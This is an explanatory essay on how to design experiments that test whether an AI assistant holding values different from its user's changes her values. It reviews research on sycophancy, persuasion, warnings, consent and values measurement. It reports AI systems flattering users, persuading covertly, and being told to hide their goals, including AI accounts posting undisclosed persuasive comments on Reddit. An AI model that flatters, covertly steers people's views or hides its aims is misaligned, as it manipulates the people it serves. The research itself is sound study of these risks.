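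### Disagreement is different from value mismatch

Suppose the woman says she is thinking of turning down a job with long hours so she can stay near her mother. A family-minded assistant and an achievement-minded one could each support her or argue against her.

| | Supports turning the job down | Argues for taking the job |
|---|---|---|
| Family-minded assistant | "Your mother will have you nearby when she needs you." | "The salary would pay for the care your mother needs." |
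| Achievement-minded assistant | "Those hours would leave you no time for the management course." | "Refusing would set your career back." |

The family-minded assistant that argues for the job shares her values and disagrees only about how to act on them. The achievement-minded assistant supports her decision but treats her career as what matters. Whether an assistant agrees with a person's decision is therefore a poor guide to whether it shares their priorities.

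An AI told to contradict everyone has no stable priorities. It would recommend ambition to the woman and family to an ambitious man. If she changed her mind about the job, it would argue against her new view, whereas the achievement-minded assistant would start agreeing with her.

Over many evenings, a mismatched assistant will probably contradict its user more often than a matched one, because she will keep making choices that it ranks low. An experimenter can separate the effect of different values from the effect of frequent disagreement by building all four versions in the table, or by choosing dilemmas in which both assistants would give the same advice for different reasons. But frequent disagreement is part of what living with a mismatched assistant would be like, so an experiment that removes it estimates something narrower than the everyday effect. It makes sense to include both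 a mismatched assistant that disagrees as often as its values lead it to and one that disagrees no more often than the matched assistant.

Other traits can change along with values. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, compared warmer models with the originals on the same questions, with and without a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. This let them separate errors caused by going along with the user from errors the model would have made anyway. If the family-minded assistant is also warmer, it may therefore be more agreeable and less accurate too. Values can also shift when researchers vary another trait. Ibrahim and colleagues set out to vary agreement in their trial, but the sycophantic AI's advice was also more self-focused and less concerned with other people than the advice in the other arms.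 This difference is close to Schwartz's contrast between self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

### What sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots did to political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of chatbot in three experiments with 3,285 people in total. They studied attitudes after one short conversation, so their results don't show what happens to values.

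In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with an unprompted chatbot that had no special instructions, one with a sycophantic chatbot told to validate their views, and one with a disagreeable chatbot told to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives. The control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were.

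The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and new topics (abortion, immigration and universal healthcare). The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It dropped the unprompted chatbot and split the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots into versions that gave facts and versions that only validated or disagreed.

Attitude extremity is how far a person's view lies from the middle of the scale. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the unprompted chatbot did not significantly increase extremity.

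The abstract states that disagreeable chatbots "decreased" extremity and certainty, but does not say what the decrease was relative to. Regression to the mean alone could produce a before-and-after drop. According to Iyer, the 2.28-point fall in extremity is relative to the control condition, where the same regression could occur. Neither the abstract nor Iyer gives a matching figure for certainty, so that decrease could be relative to the control group, to the participants' own earlier answers or to the sycophantic group.

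Conlon and Schwardmann summarize the same work more cautiously, writing that the explicitly sycophantic and anti-sycophantic models "sometimes" shifted attitudes. A report of no difference between the disagreeable chatbot and the control could therefore be right about certainty, or about one of the experiments, without contradicting the 2.28-point fall. There is reasonable evidence that contradiction can make opinions slightly less extreme, but weaker evidence that it does so reliably or makes people less certain.

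The control also affects how large the result looks. If both extremity figures are relative to the dogs-and-cats group, the sycophantic and disagreeable groups ended up about 5 points apart. An experiment with only those two groups would have found the 5-point gap but not that each group accounted for roughly half of it. Thinking about gun control can't explain the gap, since both groups did that and moved in opposite directions.

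People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more than the disagreeable ones and chose them more often. They saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, though both argued for one side. The woman might also call her assistant biased because it contradicts her, so asking her about bias can't replace checking whether she has noticed its values.

The finding on enjoyment depends on the comparison too. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one. This may be partly because their tasks were mostly economic rather than political. But people could also prefer agreement to contradiction without wanting more agreement than ordinary chatbots already provide.

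### Why the amount of information has to match

In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, participants whose sycophantic chatbot gave facts ended up with more extreme attitudes than those whose disagreeable chatbot gave facts. When the chatbots gave no facts, the sycophantic and disagreeable versions did not differ significantly in their effect on attitudes. The researchers concluded that one-sided facts drove the effect on attitudes, while validation drove enjoyment. Finding a significant difference only with facts doesn't prove that facts widened the gap, but a much larger study points to the same conclusion.

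Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion prompts. The basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinions by 8.34 points out of 100 relative to a control group. The prompt that emphasised facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points. Some prompts based on psychological strategies, including moral reframing (presenting an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values), did worse than the basic one.

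The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which they call information density. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, and information density explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. So moral reframing may have done badly because appealing to shared values doesn't persuade, or because the model offered fewer facts when it used that approach. A study of value mismatch has the same problem, because the mismatched AI may also differ from its comparison in how many facts it offers.

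Suppose the achievement-minded assistant cites salaries and promotion rates and makes 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the family-minded one talks about closeness and makes 5. If the figure of 0.30 points per claim applied here, the extra 7 claims would shift opinions by about 2.1 points, almost as much as Rathje's disagreeable chatbot did. The researchers might attribute that entire shift to the difference in values.

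The 0.30 is only a rough guide. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, so prompts that produced more facts may have been more persuasive for other reasons too. They also measured political opinions, which are easier to change than values. Still, their result is a strong reason to count claims in every arm.

To match the information the two assistants give, an experiment should equalize how many claims they make, how accurate those claims are and how new they are to the user. The facts themselves can differ. An assistant expresses its values partly through what it chooses to mention, so identical facts would remove much of the difference that the experiment is meant to test.

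Telling the less informative assistant to add facts could make it less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues prompted the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 with other prompts, but the share rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. A safer method is to write an equally long list of checked facts for each assistant and limit how many it can use in a reply.

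It is harder to control how much of what each assistant says is new to the participant. The woman has thought about her mother's expectations for years and may never have looked at the management course, so the mismatched assistant can tell her more that she hasn't considered, even if both assistants make the same number of claims. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect something similar explains why their ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first leaning despite flattering them. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer. Researchers could ask participants to list their own considerations before each conversation and count how many the assistant added.

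### Matching the assistants and checking the transcripts

The simplest way to keep tone the same is to use one model and one set of instructions, changing only the part about values. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. Any extra processing should also be the same in every arm. In their study, a second model removed validation from the neutral replies, while the sycophantic replies came from a single prompt, so the editing could have introduced small differences. Researchers studying values could send both assistants' replies through the same editor, with an instruction to even out warmth and length and leave the recommendation alone.

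A model may not behave as instructed, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models before the study, had a language model judge a sample of the real conversations and asked participants what their AI had been like. In one of their single-conversation experiments, participants rated the sycophantic AI 0.73 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for validation and recognition of their strengths, but ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly (*d* = 0.07). A value experiment should aim for AIs that participants rate differently on values but similarly on practical advice and new perspectives.

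Conlon and Schwardmann show how to check transcripts in more detail. They listed 201 considerations across their 30 tasks and noted which decision each one favoured. A language model marked which considerations the chatbot raised in each conversation and rated the chatbot's agreement and flattery from 1 to 9. People rated a random subset to test the model's ratings. For the woman's experiment, the list would also record which value each consideration appeals to. Researchers could then check whether the two AI assistants raise equally many considerations and differ mainly in the values behind them.

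A chatbot's replies in a transcript also depend on what the user says, so Conlon and Schwardmann analysed its first replies to 60 standard opening messages, which no participant could have influenced. In those replies, the ordinary chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the user's leaning, compared with 29 points in full conversations, so most of the one-sidedness was present before users could encourage it. The same test could show whether the achievement-minded assistant is colder or wordier from the start, or becomes so because its users argue with it.

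Users may also write different amounts. Lee reports that people in Hall and Hart's experiment wrote longer replies to the challenging chatbot than to the validating one. Limits on turns or time can limit this difference. Ibrahim and colleagues required 7 to 20 turns in their three-week trial, and Conlon and Schwardmann allowed two and a half to four minutes. Within these limits, researchers should match the assistants' replies and treat any extra writing by users as a result of the experiment.

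Researchers should also decide in advance how closely the assistants must match, because a small pilot can easily miss a difference that matters. For example, if each extra claim adds 0.30 points, the assistants would have to be within 1.6 claims of each other to keep the effect of information below half a point.

If the assistants differ in more than their values, adjusting for the difference statistically afterwards is a poor solution. Suppose curious participants get more facts from the family-minded assistant by asking questions, while the achievement-minded one offers them to everyone. Comparing only conversations with equal numbers of facts would then compare curious people in one arm with all kinds of people in the other, which would undo the random assignment.

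## Deciding what participants are told about the AI's values

If the researchers tell the family-first woman on the first day that they have set up her assistant to put achievement first, she may argue with it or ignore its career advice. They would then be studying people who are on their guard. She may also guess why they keep giving her the values questionnaire, and adjust her answers. If the researchers tell her nothing, she will probably use the assistant as she would any other. But she will not have fully consented, because she will have agreed to two months of conversations without knowing that they might change what matters to her.

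Telling participants about the AI's values can cause two different problems. Participants may resist the assistant, which changes how much it influences them. They may also change only how they answer the study's questions, in which case the assistant's influence is the same but the study measures it incorrectly.

### Demand effects

A demand effect is a change in participants' answers caused by their guesses about what the researchers expect. The psychologist Martin Orne argued in 1962 that people try to be good subjects and help confirm the hypothesis. If everyone in an experiment made the same guess, answers in all the arms would shift together and the comparison between arms would still be valid. In a study of mismatch, the guesses would probably differ. A participant whose assistant keeps mentioning promotions may suspect that the researchers expect her to become more ambitious, while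 one whose assistant emphasizes family has no reason to suspect this. If both give the answers they think are expected, the arms will differ even though nobody's values have changed.

Estimates vary of how much people change their answers when they know what a study is testing. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random part of them what each experiment was testing. On average, this did not change the results. Even offering people money to answer as the researchers hoped had an effect only some of the time. By contrast, *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately hinted at the expected answer, and found an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations toward it. The expected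 result for a new study ranged from a shift of 0.89 standard deviations toward the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the evidence from economics and concluded that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

Mummolo and Peterson's respondents took short online surveys and each saw only one version of the material, so they had little basis for guessing the study's purpose. A participant who talks with an assistant for 60 evenings has all that time to work out why she was given it, and she answers the same questionnaire at least twice. Researchers studying values should therefore take more precautions against such guessing than they would in a ten-minute survey.

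One precaution is a cover story that is true but broader than the hypothesis. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) told volunteers that the study was about how people use AI writing tools, then asked them at the end what they thought it had been about. An experiment on differing values could be described as a study of "how people use AI assistants to think through everyday decisions." The closing question is worth copying, but the 2026 study also used the answers to exclude people who had guessed the purpose. When one arm talks with an AI that holds different values, participants in that arm have more to notice, so excluding those who guess correctly would remove more people, and different kinds of people, from it. It is safer to keep everyone and report how many guessed correctly in each arm.

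Guessing a study's purpose correctly doesn't prove that a participant's answers are biased. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, 73 per cent of respondents correctly thought that one aim was to learn how such creators affect political attitudes. The researchers used turnout records to identify the 28 per cent of participants who said they had voted but hadn't. If people giving false answers to look good had produced the result, the effect should have been larger in this group, but it was nearly identical.

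Researchers could also measure participants' values separately from the conversations, by sending the values questionnaire as its own survey some weeks before the first conversation and again after the last one, mixed in with questions about unrelated subjects. If they send the survey under another name, they will also have to explain that to participants afterwards.

Where doubt remains, de Quidt (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposes creating a demand effect on purpose to measure how large it can get. Just before the final questionnaire, the researchers would tell one random group that they expect achievement to have become more important to participants, and another that they expect it to have become less important. If the groups then rate achievement at 4.25 and 4.15, open hints in opposite directions have produced a gap of only 0.1. Private guesses are unlikely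 to produce a larger gap, so they are unlikely to explain a difference of 0.2 between the mismatched and matched arms. Across 11 classic economics tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which is modest but about half the effect of 0.25 in the first section's worked example.

### Experiments on warnings and disclosure

Most experiments on disclosure have tested whether people who know about an AI's slant are harder to persuade in a single session.

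A warning failed most clearly in two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in Science Advances and described by Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some first read a list of arguments for the tests, and some wrote with an AI tool that suggested phrases favouring the tests. Those who used the tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone, and the tool had a stronger effect than the list. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words.

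The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers recorded everyone's attitudes weeks in advance. They warned some participants about the tool's bias before the task and told others right after it. Neither group's attitudes shifted less than those of participants who were told nothing. Most participants had not noticed a slant, and according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who used the tool called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

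Warnings did work in three studies of chatbots. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen, and a quarter read that AI models have biases in no particular direction, which their makers try to correct. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed, and for half of them the message also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

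Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who saw the blank screen, by 0.93 among those who saw the plain message about the opposing party, and by 0.86 among those who saw the message with the photograph. The messages therefore reduced the persuasive effect by 23 and 28 per cent respectively. ChatGPT had the same instructions in all three conditions, which differed only in the reputation it was given.

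Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a larger reduction. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy, and varied only what people saw on the survey page. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, and by 13.1 with a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. It rose by 6.3 points in a third group, who saw the same label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. Because the card gave all this information at once, the experiment can't show which part mattered.

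In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave participants a few sentences of general advice, saying that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this kind of warning cut the change in people's political views by 48 per cent. Trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance.

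A fourth chatbot study found the opposite pattern, in which trust fell but influence barely changed. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with an AI that took their side. A banner stating that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong" reduced their moral trust in it by 0.18 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on how right they felt or on their willingness to make amends.

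This result doesn't rule out a drop of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt, which is more than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Every participant talked to the sycophantic AI, so the experiment can't show what share of the AI's influence the banner removed.

Only one of these studies showed people an AI's values. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey and turned its answers into a bar chart. They then asked 149 people in India and the US to write two short texts using the AI's suggestions. Among people who saw no chart, an average of 36 per cent of the text came from the AI. Reliance was about 20 per cent lower on average across the three groups that saw a chart, but the difference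 was statistically significant in only one of them, where the AI's share was 24 per cent.

Even that result is shaky. The reported test has 156 degrees of freedom, which suggests it treated the 158 texts as independent, although 79 people wrote two each and texts by the same person tend to be alike. The AI's suggestions were also mostly neutral toward the values in the chart. So the study shows what happens when people *believe* that an AI has certain values, but doesn't measure whether the AI changed people's own values.

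### Why the results conflict

The warning in the writing experiment may have been too vague, though news reports describe it differently. Science News likens it to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American describes it as a warning about misinformation. But UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that they told people the AI would be, or had been, biased. If the warning resembled a standard disclaimer, its failure is unsurprising, because *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that such disclaimers barely reduced trust and that some readers took them as a sign of honesty. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label also told people little, since at least 98 per cent of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they were talking to an AI.

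A more detailed warning does not seem to work much better. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand gave some participants a general warning and others the same warning plus a statement of which view the AI would try to make them adopt. The general warning reduced the change in views by 3.2 points out of 100, and the specific one by 3.5. Both estimates are imprecise, so a moderate difference could exist, but a warning can work without naming the AI's position.

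The general warning and the card with the chatbot's instructions both told people that someone might have set the AI up to change their minds. The AI label and the banner about sycophancy described what the system was or did, without suggesting a motive. DiGiuseppe and Robison's messages fit this distinction less neatly, because they described skewed training data but also placed the AI on the other side of a political contest. Motive is the explanation that fits most of the results, but none of these experiments varied it alone.

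The effect of a warning probably also depends on the task. A person in a debate can use a warning by arguing back. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who saw the message with the photograph wrote more and argued more, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants reported more counterarguing after reading the chatbot's instructions. When an AI is finishing a person's own sentence, that person has nobody to argue with. The people who discussed their conflicts talked with a chatbot that took their side, so they had little to object to.

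Gao and colleagues' chart had an effect in a writing task, which seems to contradict this, but they measured how much of the AI's text people used. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that people could turn down every suggestion and still move toward the AI's view, so using less of the AI's text does not show that people were less influenced by it.

The third difference is how researchers describe the source. Telling people that an AI is "biased against your party" invites them to defend their side, whereas researchers can show a bar chart of its values without accusing anyone. Gao and colleagues expected people to rely on the AI even less when the chart also showed participants' own values, but this made no significant difference. Among people who saw a chart, those whose values were further from the AI's relied on it less. However, Indian participants took 44 per cent of their text from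 the AI and Americans 18 per cent, and the analysis did not account for country, so the link may have little to do with values. A better test would give everyone the same assistant and randomly tell them either that it has different priorities or that it is biased against people like them.

These reductions could themselves be demand effects, since people who have just read that a chatbot will try to persuade them may not want to admit that it succeeded. But the extra arguing in DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts happened before participants gave their final answers, which suggests that at least some of the resistance was real. The writing experiment also counts against this explanation, because people who knew about the bias did not report smaller shifts.

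It's hard to predict how a warning would affect the woman. Her assistant keeps bringing up the management course without defending a position that she could rebut. She might dismiss those suggestions and still come to think about her evenings in terms of what she has achieved. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) argues that people can recognise an influence without being able to resist it. It's also unclear how long a warning would work, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested their disclosure in one short conversation and note that it may lose force as people get used to it.

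Researchers should randomly assign participants to an assistant that shares their values or one that doesn't, and separately randomize whether they tell participants the assistant's priorities. If they told only the mismatched group, they couldn't separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of being told. With all four groups, they can estimate the effect of an undisclosed mismatch, which is closer to ordinary use, and see how much of that effect remains when people know about the mismatch.

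### Consent to an influence that researchers partly hide

A team from the University of Zurich ran an experiment on the online forum Reddit without users' consent. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the team used 34 AI accounts to post more than 1,500 comments between November 2024 and March 2025. The comments appeared on r/ChangeMyView, a section where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The team didn't tell users that an AI had written the comments or that they were taking part in an experiment.

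The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April. Users objected to the hidden automation and to the use of their personal details without consent. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." Reddit banned the accounts, the draft paper was no longer publicly available, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. Jaidka and Ahmed write in their summary that the backlash halted the experiment, but by their own chronology it had already ended, so the users' objections came too late to protect anyone.

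The forum's purpose does not justify experimenting on its users without telling them. Someone who invites other people to change her mind has agreed to argue with them, but not to be experimented on. Because she did not know about the experiment, she could not refuse to take part, stop halfway or withdraw her data. The researchers also could not screen out people who might be harmed.

Researchers can withhold some details without taking away participants' choices. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, the consent form told people that they would talk to an AI, might encounter mildly persuasive language, could stop at any time and would learn more at the end. That was reasonable for half an hour with a fictional scenario, but a study involving two months of conversations about participants' own lives should disclose more. Researchers should tell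 participants about the risk that the conversations might affect what they consider important.

| What the researchers tell the woman | What she can consent to | Likely cost to the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| "You will talk with an AI assistant about your day." | The time and the topic | Little, but she doesn't know about the main risk |
| "The assistant may favour some values over others. They may differ from yours, and talking with it may affect your own." | The risk, without the direction | Some extra caution, similar in every arm |
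| "We set this assistant to put achievement before family." | The risk and its direction | She may resist, and she can guess the hypothesis |

The second wording is a sensible minimum for everyone. It is true in every arm, so it doesn't reveal who has the mismatched assistant. It may still weaken the effect, given how well Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked, but consent justifies that risk. Researchers should also state on the form that they are withholding some details until the end, so that participants agree to that as well. They can't assume in advance that a hidden influence will be too small to do harm. In Kalla's (2026) *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, covert argument moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, but nobody knew that beforehand.

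### Debriefing and repair

A debriefing, in which researchers explain afterwards what they did and why, can also be part of the measurement. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants first learned about the chatbot's hidden incentive and rated its advice again. They then answered the same general questions about AI assistants as at the start, including how willing they were to rely on them, before receiving the full explanation. This order lets researchers see whether the study has also damaged people's trust in other AI systems. The final measurements of values, trust and well-being have to come before the debriefing begins, because it could change all three.

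Debriefing doesn't reliably undo an AI's influence. Telling people about the biased writing tool straight after the task did not reduce the shift it had caused in their attitudes. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book with the help of a system that promoted certain titles, and could keep it or take a dollar instead. In the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points after they learned about the promotion, though some of those who kept it may have wanted it anyway.

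A change in values is harder to undo than a purchase, partly because the researchers can't tell whether the assistant changed any one person. They can estimate its average effect, but an individual's scores vary too much between surveys. An honest debriefing would tell the woman this, explain which values the assistant favoured, show her where it did so in her own conversations, and set out the considerations about family that it tended to leave out. The researchers shouldn't have a family-minded assistant talk her back, since that would be a second attempt to influence her, and she may prefer her new priorities. They should let her decide whether to keep them, then measure her values and well-being again some weeks later and offer her someone to talk to.

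Debriefing cannot undo what a participant did during the study. If she took a job with long hours in the fifth week, an explanation in the ninth comes too late to inform that choice. Researchers should therefore ask about major pending decisions before enrolling people, keep the assistant from giving value-laden advice on choices that are hard to reverse, and check for signs of distress during the study. They should also decide in advance what would make them stop the conversations early.

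## Measuring whether a person's values have changed

When the woman who puts family first fills in the values questionnaire again after two months, her answers will differ from her first ones even if the assistant hasn't changed her values. She may be in a better mood and rate everything higher, or she may still be thinking about her conversation with the assistant that evening. Her first answers may also have been unusual for her. Researchers have to rule out these explanations before they can conclude that her values have changed.

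### Scoring the PVQ-RR

The PVQ-RR has three one-sentence descriptions of a person for each of the nineteen values. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives "It is important to her to have a good time" as an example for hedonism. The descriptions never use the word "values", so they suit people who have never put their values into words. The six answers run from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Four express some similarity and two express none, because people tend to see values as desirable and mostly use the upper part of the scale.

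Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested the questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. It measured 15 of the nineteen values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most groups. Scores for narrow values are noisier than scores for broad ones because each rests on only three answers. Schwartz reports an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.72 for the nineteen values and 0.77 for the original ten. When Rahman and colleagues combined the items into the four large groups of values, alpha rose to between 0.86 and 0.93. An experimenter who wants to know whether the woman visits her mother out of care or tradition needs the narrow scores, and more participants to make up for the noise.

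To score the answers, researchers subtract each person's average rating from their score for each value. After this step, called centring, someone who rates every value 5 gets the same priority scores as someone who rates every value 3.

This invented example uses four values instead of nineteen. The woman changed only her rating of achievement between the two surveys.

| Value | First rating | Second rating | First, centred | Second, centred |
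|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 | +0.75 |
| Tradition | 4.5 | 4.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Self-direction | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Achievement | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Her average | 4.0 | 4.25 | 0 | 0 |

If she had rated all four values half a point higher because she was in a good mood, her average would also have risen by half a point, and her centred scores would not have changed. In the table, her centred score for achievement rises by 0.75, but her centred score for benevolence falls by 0.25, even though she gave the same answer as before. With nineteen values, a one-point rise in one value lowers the centred scores of the others by only about 0.05, but the drop is larger when several values rise together.

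Centring complicates one test of whether a change is real. According to the circle of values, someone who comes to care more about achievement should care less about benevolence. But when the achievement rating rises, centring automatically produces some of the fall in the benevolence score, so researchers should check whether the raw benevolence rating also fell.

Centring can also remove real information. If the assistant made the woman care more about both her career and her family, centring would hide part of the change. Borg and Bardi (2016) argue in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that a person who rates all values highly may be more guided by values in general, and that this could be linked to well-being. Centring can also affect results substantially. In a meta-analysis they cite, valuing power correlated with agreeableness at −0.57 in studies that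 used centred ratings and −0.25 in studies that used raw ones.

An experiment about priorities should still use centred scores as its main measure and report the raw scores next to them. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which other analyses should and should not use centred scores.

### Separating lasting changes from temporary ones

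A recent conversation can affect a person's answers without changing her lasting priorities, but its influence weakens with time. If a woman fills in a values questionnaire ten minutes after discussing a management course, a description of an ambitious person may seem more like her than it would several days later.

A lasting change should still be there after several weeks without the assistant. Researchers therefore need at least three measurements: one before the first conversation, one straight after a conversation, and one some weeks after the last. If the average achievement score is 0.4 points higher in the mismatched arm than in the matched arm straight after a conversation, but the arms are level a month later, the change was temporary. If the difference is 0.2 points both times, the change has lasted a month. Researchers who survey people only straight after a conversation can't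 tell whether a change is temporary or lasting.

Measuring only at the end has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a temporary change that affects a permanent decision. Rahman and colleagues point out that the values active during a judgment predict the choice especially well. If the woman replies to the job offer while talking with the assistant, it won't matter much that her usual priorities return by morning. She also talks with it every evening, so a shift that lasts an hour could recur 60 times.

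To see whether timing affects the answers, researchers could randomly assign participants to take a short survey either right after a conversation or the following afternoon. They could also adapt the instructions, as Schwartz suggests, to ask about values in a particular setting such as work. If achievement becomes more important to a participant only when she thinks about her job, the change is narrower than a shift in her general priorities.

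There is no standard waiting time after which a change counts as lasting. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 30-minute exercise still had detectable effects on people's values four weeks later, so a same-day survey may not fully capture the effects of even a single session. A follow-up after one month and another after several would show whether a change is fading.

### What talking with an AI did to people's value priorities

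Rahman and colleagues came closer than most to measuring the outcome a mismatch study needs, because they gave people the PVQ-RR before and after conversations with an AI. However, they tested whether an ordinary AI that tries not to take sides affects people's priorities, and did not assign anyone a matched or mismatched assistant.

The study recruited 200 American adults, who each completed three phases in one session. In every phase, participants read a real request for advice, wrote at least 30 words in reply and answered questions about their own values. In all three requests, personal goals conflicted with duties to other people. One came from a man choosing between a better-paid job in another city and staying where his partner wanted to live. Another concerned a teenager whose stepfather wanted him to study law, and the third concerned a young man leaving a household that depended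 on him.

Only the second phase involved AI. Three quarters of the participants discussed the request for up to ten minutes with an AI model, split equally between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models were instructed to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending anything, and their instructions named no values. The remaining quarter read a fixed text that restated the considerations already in the request and was compiled from the output of the same three models.

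To avoid showing anyone the same item twice, the researchers split the PVQ-RR into three sets of 19 items, each with one item per value. In a separate test with 100 people, scores from each set correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores from the full questionnaire. The sets worked for the four large groups of values, but the researchers did not test whether a single item could measure one of the nineteen values. The average scores from the three sets also differed by up to 0.37 points for openness to change and self-enhancement. In a simple before-and-after study, that difference could be mistaken for a real change in values, so the researchers varied the order of the sets and adjusted for them in the analysis.

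The main outcome was personal focus, which is the importance of openness to change and self-enhancement minus the importance of conservation and self-transcendence. After the conversation, personal focus had risen 0.43 points more in the ChatGPT group than in the fixed-text group, 0.38 more in the Claude group and 0.31 more in the Gemini group (standardised effects of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). Most of the change came from self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement.

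In the third phase, when people did the next task without an AI, the differences between the AI groups and the fixed-text group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant. Between the second and third phases, the fixed-text group's personal focus rose by a further 0.11 points, while that of the AI groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27. The rise in the fixed-text group therefore accounts for about a third of the narrowing, and the AI groups had returned only part of the way to where they started. Without the fixed-text group, the researchers might have concluded that much of the AI's effect had persisted.

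The results also clearly illustrate the centring problem. After the conversations, people mainly said that success mattered more to them, with little sign that they thought others mattered less. Raw scores for self-transcendence fell by only 0.01 to 0.20 points, but centred scores fell further because participants' average rating across all the items rose by 0.07 to 0.26. The centred scores could therefore overstate any loss of concern for other people.

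Three neutral models all moved people in the same direction. The researchers suggest that this is because the models lean toward the individualistic values common in Western countries, but the experiment did not test this. The AI groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second phase, so the extra time thinking about the problem could have caused the shift. The researchers did not score which course of action people's advice favoured, so the study can't show whether the shift in values changed what people recommended.

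Participants did pick up the AI's wording. A person's advice shared more of its words with her own chatbot's replies than with replies the same model had given someone else about the same request, a difference of 5 to 7 percentage points. Some of the change in questionnaire answers could likewise reflect language still fresh in people's minds. To investigate this, raters who don't know which arm a participant was in could read her advice on new dilemmas and judge which values it favours.

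The woman's score for achievement might rise after a conversation with almost any assistant, which is another reason to use a value-matched assistant as the control in an experiment on mismatch.

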